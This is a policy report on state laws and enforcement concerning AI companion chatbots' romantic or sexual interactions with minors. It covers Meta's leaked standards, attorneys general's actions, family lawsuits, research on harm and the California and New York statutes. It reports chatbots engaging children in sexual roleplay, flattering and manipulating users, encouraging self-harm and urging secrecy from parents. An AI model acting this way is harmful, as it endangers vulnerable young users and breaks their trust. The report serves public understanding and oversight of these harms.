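# Should state law bar AI chatbots from romantic or sexual interactions with minors?

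## Meta's chatbot rules and the response of state attorneys general

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks like a human and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies specialize in these chatbots. On Character.AI, for example, roughly 20 million people a month exchange text or voice messages with imitations of celebrities and fictional characters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). General assistants can also serve as companions. A lonely teenager can use OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with essays and algebra, and can also talk to it every night as a friend without changing a setting. Some state laws therefore define a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than how it is advertised. This definition covers general assistants too.

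American states are now deciding whether to allow simulated romance between chatbots and children. By autumn 2026, at least twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, and some of these laws forbid simulated romance with minors (people under 18, unless a law uses another age). Simulated romance means a chatbot expressing love or attraction to the user, or playing the user's partner, with or without sexual content. The laws place the duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available.

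People who want a "ban" may mean any of four measures, and an argument that justifies one may not justify a broader one. A state could bar only sexual content, usually by borrowing the term "sexually explicit conduct" from federal child-abuse law, where it means actual or simulated sexual acts. The chatbot could then still tell a 15-year-old that it loves her. A bar on simulated romance would prohibit that but still let the chatbot act as her best friend. A bar on all simulated companionship would prohibit both but let her use the chatbot for homework help. Barring minors from the product would end that use too.

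### What Meta's document permitted

An episode concerning chatbots and romance set off most of the legislation. On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long. Staff and contractors used it to decide which outputs to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots.

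Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A companion report, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), described sample dialogue that Meta had marked as acceptable in romantic roleplay with a minor, including lines in which the chatbot leads the user to a bed and speaks of kisses and touch. The standards also allowed an admiring remark about the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Staff were to reject any description of a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta offered its chatbots to users aged 13 and older, so this limit, as Reuters quoted it, did not cover any minor who was allowed to use them.

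Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after questions from Reuters. He said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualized roleplay between adults and minors, but conceded that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta declined to share the revised text, so outsiders could not verify the change. The company kept the provisions that allowed romantic roleplay with adults.

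The document is good evidence of what Meta's staff had agreed to tolerate but poor evidence of how often a chatbot actually courted a child, because it set the limits of acceptable output and cautioned that the outputs it allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Even so, a written permission is harder to excuse than a malfunction. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti argued in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but here people running a company had adopted guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected the company's wish to boost engagement, and two people recalled that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

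### What an attorney general can do without a new law

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can act without a law specific to chatbots. The simplest option is to send a demand letter, which is not legally binding, to warn a company that further action may follow. The attorney general can also issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and compels a company to produce documents and testimony. Finally, the attorney general can sue under the state's consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and ask a judge to order changes to the product, civil penalties and money for people who were harmed.

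Laws against deceptive and unfair business practices are not well suited to chatbot romance. To prove deception, a state has to show that what the company told the public differed from what it sold. To prove unfairness, it generally has to show an injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Neither theory makes it unlawful in itself for a chatbot to court a 15-year-old, so the attorney general has to base the case on a false assurance of safety, a missing warning or a demonstrable harm.

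### The letters

The attorneys general had begun writing to Meta before Reuters published. On May 27, 2025, offices from 28 states sent a letter (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025) citing tests in which The Wall Street Journal had drawn Meta's celebrity personas into sexual roleplay. In one test, the user identified as a 14-year-old girl, and a persona with the voice of the wrestler John Cena continued into a graphic scene. The officials asked Meta whether users under 18 could still access "sexual or romantic role-play" and whether the company intended to stop it. Their question about romance was more direct than any in later letters, and they wanted answers by June 10.

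On August 25, 2025, after the Reuters report, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent a letter from the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions to the heads of Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Character.AI and several smaller companion services. The signatories wrote that chatbots were engaging in conduct that "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws", and that this conduct was not excusable just because a machine did it. They asked for no particular safeguard. Their standard was "Don't hurt kids", which they called "an easy bright line". A company could not tell from that standard whether a chatbot may play a 16-year-old's boyfriend in a story without sex. The association noted in its announcement that the letter "does not propose specific enforcement actions".

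The letter also combined two passages of the Reuters report when it accused Meta of approving assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The quoted words are Reuters' summary of what Meta had removed. The age comes from the disturbing example of the remark about a child's body, which Reuters did not describe as roleplay.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could do more than write a letter to OpenAI, because they supervise charities and could object to its restructuring. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, has its headquarters in San Francisco, and in 2025 wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. On September 5, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board about the suicide of a California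 teenager and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both after long exchanges with ChatGPT. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. *Too Much Chatter?*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that they also reminded the board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review". Bonta observed that the review gave OpenAI a reason besides user safety to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

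This leverage produced a signed memorandum, dated October 27, 2025, in which the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI agreed to meet regularly with his office and accepted a San Francisco court's jurisdiction over disputes. On young users, OpenAI promised only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which a company would break only by doing almost nothing. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that state's conditions, which concern governance. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety. Those powers could one day matter a good deal for children, but neither agreement contains a rule about romance.

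The longest list of demands came on December 9, 2025, in a letter to thirteen companies that the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led the group of 42 attorneys general, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*; California and Texas did not sign. The group asked the companies to commit to sixteen safeguards by January 16, 2026. Most of these, including safety tests before release, permanent on-screen warnings, outside audits and recall procedures, address "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (flattery and falsehoods that feed a user's beliefs) and would protect adults as much as children. Two bear directly on sexual or romantic talk with minors. The attorneys general asked companies to prevent unlawful outputs that encourage grooming on children's accounts, and to adjust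 conversations by age so that young children do not meet "the same levels of violent and sexual outputs as fully-grown adults". Read literally, the second request would reduce sexual content for young children without eliminating it, and would not restrict non-sexual romance with teenagers.

In this letter, the attorneys general also described conversations that "parents have publicly reported", in which adult personas pursued romances with children and told them to hide the relationship from their parents, and a persona aged 21 tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. But the footnotes mostly cite a test by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. Its adult researchers, working with another group, Heat Initiative, opened Character.AI accounts registered to children, talked with 50 chatbots for 50 hours and logged 669 interactions they classed as harmful. The test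 shows what the chatbots would do on a child's account when adults were looking for harmful responses, but not how often real children had such conversations. The attorneys general said many of their offices had received similar complaints, but they gave no numbers.

### Investigations and suits by governments

On August 18, 2025, four days after the Reuters report, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, which lets Meta's users make their own chatbots. The investigation was about whether the companies had deceptively marketed chatbots as sources of mental-health support, not about romantic interactions. An earlier Texas investigation of Character.AI, from December 2024, concerned the state's rules on minors' privacy and safety online.

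The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, followed in September 2025 with orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing. The agency asked how they test for harm to children, restrict children's use and make money from engagement. The answers could provide information that the attorneys general lack, but the procedure is slow. An earlier 6(b) study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024.

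In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI under the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws, alleging that the company had presented its product as safe while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The same month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), Bonta demanded an immediate stop to sexual deepfakes, including images of children, made with xAI's model Grok. Because making or distributing child sexual abuse material is already a crime, Bonta did not need to argue that it should be banned.

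In the largest action, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that this trust was then abused when ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They are suing under consumer-protection law and seek penalties, damages and orders to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders.

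The states suing OpenAI object mainly to something like simulated companionship, rather than to romance. They say ChatGPT's design simulates human compassion, and Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused it of "pretending to be their fake friend". A win on that theory could restrict more than a ban on romance would, and it would apply to a general-purpose assistant. Large sums are at stake. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims over children's safety.

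### The families' suits against Character.AI

Parents sued before the states did. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the chatbot had acted as his romantic partner, engaged him in sexual conversation and drawn him towards his death, and that the company had designed it to create this kind of attachment. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go forward and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In such a ruling, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, without finding that they are, and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy.

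Two other cases alleged a range of harms. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, alleged in September 2025 that chatbots had held sexual conversations with her and failed to get her help when she talked about killing herself. In Texas, two families sued together in December 2024, each on behalf of a child who had survived. One was a girl who had allegedly been exposed to sexualized content from the age of nine. The other was a 17-year-old boy whose parents alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents was an understandable response to limits on screen time. His mother, testifying as "Jane Doe," told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that she was suing the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of knowingly aiding the product's development.

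The children's deaths and their use of Character.AI are established facts, but a trial would have had to decide whether the conversations caused the deaths. The more important question for a ban on romance is whether any harm came from the romantic talk, the sexual content, or the chatbot's failure to respond to a child in crisis. A simulated love affair was the core of the complaint only in the Setzer case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families on undisclosed terms, and no jury heard the evidence. By then, Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s.

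### How far existing law has reached

Meta removed its rule allowing romantic chats with minors because a reporter asked about it, eleven days before the 44 attorneys general sent their letter. Existing law had more effect at OpenAI, which needed the consent of two state attorneys general to reorganize, and at Character.AI, where families obtained compensation through private settlements. But most companies do not need such consent, and a private settlement does not bind other operators. None of the letters, agreements or settlements established that simulated romance with a minor is unlawful.

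A statute could set that rule in advance, so the state would not have to prove deception or injury in each case. That is its appeal, and also the reason to ask for good evidence before passing one, because an operator could no longer defend itself by showing that a particular conversation did no harm. A ban on romance would not replace the older laws, because a chatbot that never professed love could still do much of what the families and the eight states complain of, such as encouraging suicide or giving false medical advice.

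## Evidence of harm and the companies' own safeguards

The case for a ban on simulated romance depends on whether such romance harms minors and whether companies already prevent it. Some researchers pose as teenagers, as ParentsTogether's did, which shows what the product will do but not how often children encounter it. Others survey teenagers or log what they type, which shows how common a use is but not how it affects them. To find an effect, researchers have to follow users over time or randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot, and almost no studies of romance have done either.

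### Tests by adults posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, ran the best-known test with Stanford School of Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) covers companion apps including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and concludes that they pose "unacceptable risks" to anyone under 18. The Markup (2025) reported that the chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of any age and that one would play out a scene between an adult and a minor. Darja Djordjevic of Stanford said she was surprised by how quickly conversations turned explicit. The nonprofit's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI acknowledges that the service had some guardrails for teenagers but still rates it unacceptable.

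These results are strong evidence that the safeguards of early 2025 did not work.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports a smaller test, in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers and put six harmful proposals to each of ten chatbots. The two companion chatbots endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight therapy chatbots endorsed 25%. One of the proposals was to date an older teacher, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. Two companion chatbots are too few to represent the market, but the test reveals a danger that a ban on romance would miss, since a chatbot can encourage a girl to date her teacher without flirting with her.

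### How common chatbot romance is

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, found that 19% of high-school students said they or a friend had used AI "to have a romantic relationship" during the past school year. The sample was about 1,000 students in grades 9 to 12, according to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). Because the question included friends, several students could answer yes about the same relationship, so the share who had one themselves is probably well below 19%.

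A British survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16 has the same weakness. The education group Male Allies UK found that 20% knew a peer who was in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, as Kim Hye-kyung (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. More than a quarter of the boys said they preferred the attention of an AI partner to that of a real person, but this stated preference doesn't show that they had given up on girls.

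Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports the most quoted figure, that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, whether or not the use was romantic. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 defined companions as "digital friends or characters" and included tools like ChatGPT. Michael Robb, who led the research, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general chatbots. About a third had used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that combines romance with friendship, emotional support, roleplay and conversation practice.

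Records of what children type provide better evidence. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) analyzed keystrokes from January to September 2025 by 3,363 young people whose parents had installed the monitoring app Aura. They divided the data into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one user typed into one AI app on one day. A language model labeled the themes after the researchers had checked its labels against those of human coders. The study counted affectionate but non-sexual scenes as romantic roleplay and explicit ones as sexual roleplay, a distinction close to the one legislators have to draw.

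Sexual roleplay appeared on 15% of user-app-days and romantic roleplay on 8%. About 16% of the users had typed sexual roleplay at least once, and about 15% had typed romantic roleplay. Both were more common among the youngest users. Among those under 12, sexual roleplay appeared on 11% to 19% of user-app-days, depending on age. At 16 and 17, neither kind exceeded 8%. Children also typed more on days with sexual or romantic roleplay than on days when they used the chatbot as a tool.

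The percentages don't describe American children in general, because everyone in the sample already used AI apps. Parents who pay for monitoring may be unusually watchful, or may have a child they already worry about. Some of the youngest "users" were probably older relatives on a shared device. The researchers could not see the chatbots' replies, so they could not tell whether the child or the chatbot began a love scene. They left out apps such as Instagram and Snapchat, where a chatbot is only one feature.

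The study is still relevant to how a ban should be worded. Romantic and sexual roleplay often occurred on the same day in the same app, so a rule against sexual content alone would cover only part of many of these conversations. More than 100 users typed romantic roleplay into ChatGPT, so a law limited to apps sold as companions would miss some of this roleplay.

### Whether it harms them

Almost all the research on effects concerns companionship or emotional support rather than romance. It consistently finds that young people who turn to chatbots for these things are worse off than those who do not. In a survey of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, reported by the University of Ottawa, about 21% had asked a chatbot for emotional help or advice about relationships, and these students were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. Gault's *Massive New Study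 Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found more loneliness among the third who used AI as a companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used AI. This comparison covers every use of AI, including homework.

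None of these surveys can show whether chatbots make children lonely or lonely children seek out chatbots. The JED Foundation, a mental-health group, surveyed 5,500 students and found that those who used AI when in distress had worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its vice president of research, Kayla Anderson, said the data could not show which came first, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Anne Maheux, who led the keystroke study, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that struggling children may seek out chatbots, which may then make things worse.

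*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, which makes it better suited to separating cause from effect. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use had no significant effect, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The loneliness finding is a weak basis for a law about minors because it depends on the choice of questionnaire and comes from a study of adults.

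The review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research on chatbot romance as in its infancy and reliant on observational data. One study it covers found that romantic use of AI was not rare among American young adults. In another, people in relationships with chatbots described both good and bad outcomes. This evidence is too limited to show either that chatbot romance usually harms 16-year-olds or that it is harmless.

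The lawsuits cannot fill the gap in the evidence, because families sue when a child has died or been hurt, and the cases leave out children who had similar conversations and came to no harm. Some overlap between chatbot use and suicide would also occur by chance. According to AJMC (2026), 64% of American teenagers have used a chatbot, and about one in five high-school students said in 2023 that they had considered attempting suicide. A transcript may still be strong evidence about one child, but it can rarely separate the effect of the romantic exchanges from that of the chatbot's mishandling of a crisis.

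### The argument for keeping minors off companions

Common Sense Media bases its case on the design of the products rather than on proof that romance causes harm. Michael Robb explained in a presentation on the rating that companions claim feelings they don't have and encourage attachment. They also collect personal data and produce sexual content and dangerous advice. Teenagers are still developing critical thinking and emotional regulation, according to Common Sense Media (2025), and the services lack meaningful ways to check age. The group concluded in Tech Policy Press that no one under 18 should use companions.

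This is an argument for barring minors from companion products, and sexual content is only one of the reasons. If the danger is attachment, a chatbot playing a devoted best friend could be as risky as one playing a boyfriend, and a ban on romance would leave most of the problem in place. Romance could plausibly create an especially strong attachment, since it adds affection and intimacy to the chatbot's constant approval, but nobody has measured the difference in teenagers.

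Professional bodies share much of the concern. The American Psychological Association warned in a June 2025 health advisory that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy and intentions. It called for safeguards so that simulated relationships do not displace real ones, but did not ask for a ban on minors' use. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents that chatbots cannot replace human relationships. Both groups rely largely on what is known about child development. For example, neurologist Frances Jensen explains in Brain & Life that the social parts of the teenage brain are developing rapidly while the areas that govern judgment and impulse control are unfinished.

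Psychologists also worry about what teenagers learn from a chatbot partner that never objects, since a real partner gets bored, wants to see friends and sometimes says no. Maheux and her colleagues suggest that chatbot romance could teach children to expect relationships without conflict or any duty to care for the other person, and could make them more anxious about dating. They also note that sexual exploration is normal for teenagers. The concern is reasonable, but their study did not measure whether chatbot romance has these effects.

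But many young people say chatbots help them. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental-health advice. More than 90% of those who did so found the advice helpful, according to Brain & Life. In a survey of adolescents by Myers and colleagues, 65% believed AI had helped them or a friend, while 9% reported harmful experiences. Users may like bad advice, particularly when it flatters them. Still, AJMC reports that four in ten teenagers with a recent major depressive episode receive no mental-health care, so the alternative to a chatbot is often no care.

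Teenagers also use chatbots to practice social situations and to ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask at home. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of the children who used AI had practiced conversations or social skills with it, and 57% had asked about their health or body. Researchers at Arizona State University think immediate, nonjudgmental advice from chatbots could help teenagers develop emotionally, but that chatbots could also interfere with how they learn to handle relationships.

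These benefits are a strong argument against barring minors from chatbots and a weaker one against barring companionship. They are a much weaker argument against banning romance, because a chatbot can explain contraception or help a shy boy plan what to say to a girl without pretending to be in love with him. A ban on romance would mainly deprive some teenagers of romantic fiction and roleplay that they enjoy and that may do them no harm.

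### What the companies changed

In late August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to hold romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. Such training makes these responses less likely, but a long or cleverly worded conversation may still produce them. Meta also limited teenagers to characters intended for education and creativity. In October, it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters or block particular ones. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant, Meta AI.

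Independent tests of Meta AI have mostly concerned mental health. In 2025, Common Sense Media found that it regularly missed clear signs of self-harm and helped plan dangerous activities. In November, after the retraining, the group tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that all four handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but still failed to recognize common mental-health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025). The November test did not cover romance, so it does not show whether Meta fixed the problem Reuters exposed.

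Character.AI made the simplest change, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime. They could still make stories and videos with its characters. The ban covers friendly chats as well as romantic ones, so the company doesn't have to judge whether a particular line is flirtatious. But it works only if the company knows who is under 18. Character.AI uses its own model to estimate age and an outside service to verify it, and a child who passes as an adult gets the full product. The ParentsTogether test and the keystroke study both predate the change, so neither can show how many children still get past the age checks.

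OpenAI continued to allow teenagers on ChatGPT but tried to give them a more restricted version. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The teenager's account then gets stricter limits on sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, and the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The parent cannot ordinarily read the conversations. A teenager can avoid these controls by using ChatGPT without signing in or by opening another account.

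Age prediction is meant to cover children whose parents have not set up parental controls. OpenAI began rolling it out globally in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when it is active and how it is used. If the system predicts that the user is a minor, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage limits. Adults placed under these limits by mistake can lift them by verifying their age with a selfie or identity document.

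The system can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, an error that would give them the adult version. OpenAI can identify more minors by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but then more adults have to provide a selfie or an identity document to get the adult version.

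These errors matter more if the adult version is erotic. In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI itself cited higher priorities, according to Tom's Guide, and a spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

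xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way. In July 2025, it added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character who became more sexual as the user raised an affection score. Grok also has a Kids Mode, which is supposed to filter content for younger users, but someone has to turn it on. Common Sense Media reported in January 2026 that Grok failed to identify teenage users reliably and produced sexual material even in Kids Mode. Of the four companies, xAI offers the clearest reason to doubt that the market will settle on a ban by itself.

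### Rules that companies can reverse

A company can withdraw a safeguard as easily as it introduced one. Meta's staff had given written approval for chatbots to talk romantically with children before the company disowned the policy, and its suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters was always meant to be temporary. OpenAI promised erotica, shelved it five months later, and could change its mind again. Companies also have a commercial reason to relax their rules, since users who feel attached to a chatbot are likely to come back. A statute would prevent companies from dropping the safeguards it required, and would bind companies like xAI that never promised them.

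The companies reply that they can act faster than a legislature and adjust as they learn. Character.AI's record supports this, because it ended open-ended chat for minors when no state law required it to. Altman had also said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not flirt with users under 18. But if a company already intends to follow such a rule, a law requiring the same thing adds little burden beyond the risk of being sued when the safeguard fails. That risk is larger if the law requires the chatbot never to break the rule than if it requires only reasonable precautions.

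## What state laws forbid chatbots to do with minors

State laws that forbid the same chatbot outputs can place very different burdens on operators. A reasonable-measures rule requires an operator to take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from producing the listed outputs for minors, so an occasional failure is not necessarily a violation. A foreseeable-capability rule is much harder to comply with, because it bars the operator from offering minors any chatbot that could foreseeably produce those outputs.

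### California's law on sexual images

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures against "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" and against the chatbot directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct. The law also lets injured people sue without waiting for the state and recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

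Because of the word "visual", the law doesn't cover most of what companion chatbots produce, which is text. A chatbot can describe a sexual encounter to a 13-year-old, or tell her every night that it loves her, without showing her a picture. Even the romantic sample dialogue in Meta's document would probably have been legal.

The law's author, Senator Steve Padilla, tried to fix this with SB 300, which would have covered every kind of sexually explicit material and replaced "reasonable measures" with an unconditional duty to prevent it. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

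### The veto of AB 1064

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. As introduced, it would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The narrower version that reached Newsom would still have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

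Newsom said he supported the goal but that restrictions this broad "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, as Newsday (2025) reported. His objection has some force, because even a company that trained and tested its chatbot carefully can hardly show that no teenager will ever get it to write a sex scene. A cautious company would then exclude minors altogether, even from homework help. AB 1064's supporters could answer that the word "foreseeably" would have excused failures a company couldn't have predicted, but a company would struggle to argue that a failure was unforeseeable once testers had published similar examples.

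Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot initiative. In January 2026, it merged the initiative with a rival one from OpenAI to form the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Child-safety advocates and civil-society groups criticized both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature, and the two sponsors halted the campaign. Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill took up the initiative's framework.

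### Adam's Law and its clause on romance

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The final text requires an operator that admits minors to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

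The romance clause seems to be a late addition. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill for its July 1 hearing included claims of sentience and excessive flattery in the list of forbidden outputs, but not romance. OpenAI accepted the addition. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter urging Newsom to sign, the company wrote that its rules for users under 18 already prohibit romantic engagement.

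Other clauses limit companionship without forbidding it. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to feel emotion or to understand the child because of a special relationship, and from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a minor can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. A chatbot could still be friendly within these limits if it did not present itself as a friend with feelings.

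SB 1119's limits on sexual content are oddly narrow, and less clear than its limits on declarations of love. It bars "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material, where SB 243 referred to sexually explicit conduct. California's legal test for obscenity excludes work with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and a good deal of explicit writing is not obscene. A chatbot that wrote a sex scene between two fictional adults for a 15-year-old might break neither the obscenity clause nor the romance clause.

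Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue over a breach of the romance clause, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. SB 1119 drops the $1,000 minimum in damages that SB 243 offered.

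The law also requires independent audits beginning by 2029, but it exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion services, including those that mainly offer a simulated partner.

### A six-month gap in California

SB 1119 appears to repeal the old protections before the new ones begin. Its opening section rewrites the part of SB 243 that contained the duties toward known minors, and leaves those duties out. The bill sets no later start date for that section, and California bills normally take effect on January 1 of the following year. But the new list of forbidden outputs doesn't take effect until July 1, 2027.

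Read literally, this means that from January through June 2027 no California chatbot law will require operators to keep sexually explicit images from minors. Operators will still need a protocol for talk of suicide, and the laws against child sexual abuse material and deceptive business practices will still apply. The duty to determine a user's age has no delayed date, so it would begin six months before the protections it is supposed to trigger. The legislature almost certainly didn't intend this result, but a court would have difficulty reading the wording any other way. The most reliable fix would be an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it.

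SB 243 never covered romantic interactions, so the gap does not change the rules on them. California will continue to allow chatbots to have romantic interactions with minors until July 2027.

### New York's ban on implied relationships

New York passed its first companion-chatbot law in 2025 as part of the state budget. The law requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline (WSKG, 2025). It has no special rules for minors and does not limit sexual or romantic talk.

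Governor Kathy Hochul signed a far broader law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. It does not use the word "romance", but it forbids outputs "stating or implying" that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user, which plainly covers a chatbot that claims to be the user's boyfriend. It also forbids suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional person who is alive or has human emotions. Hochul said the law would end minors' access to chatbots that pretend to be their "friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

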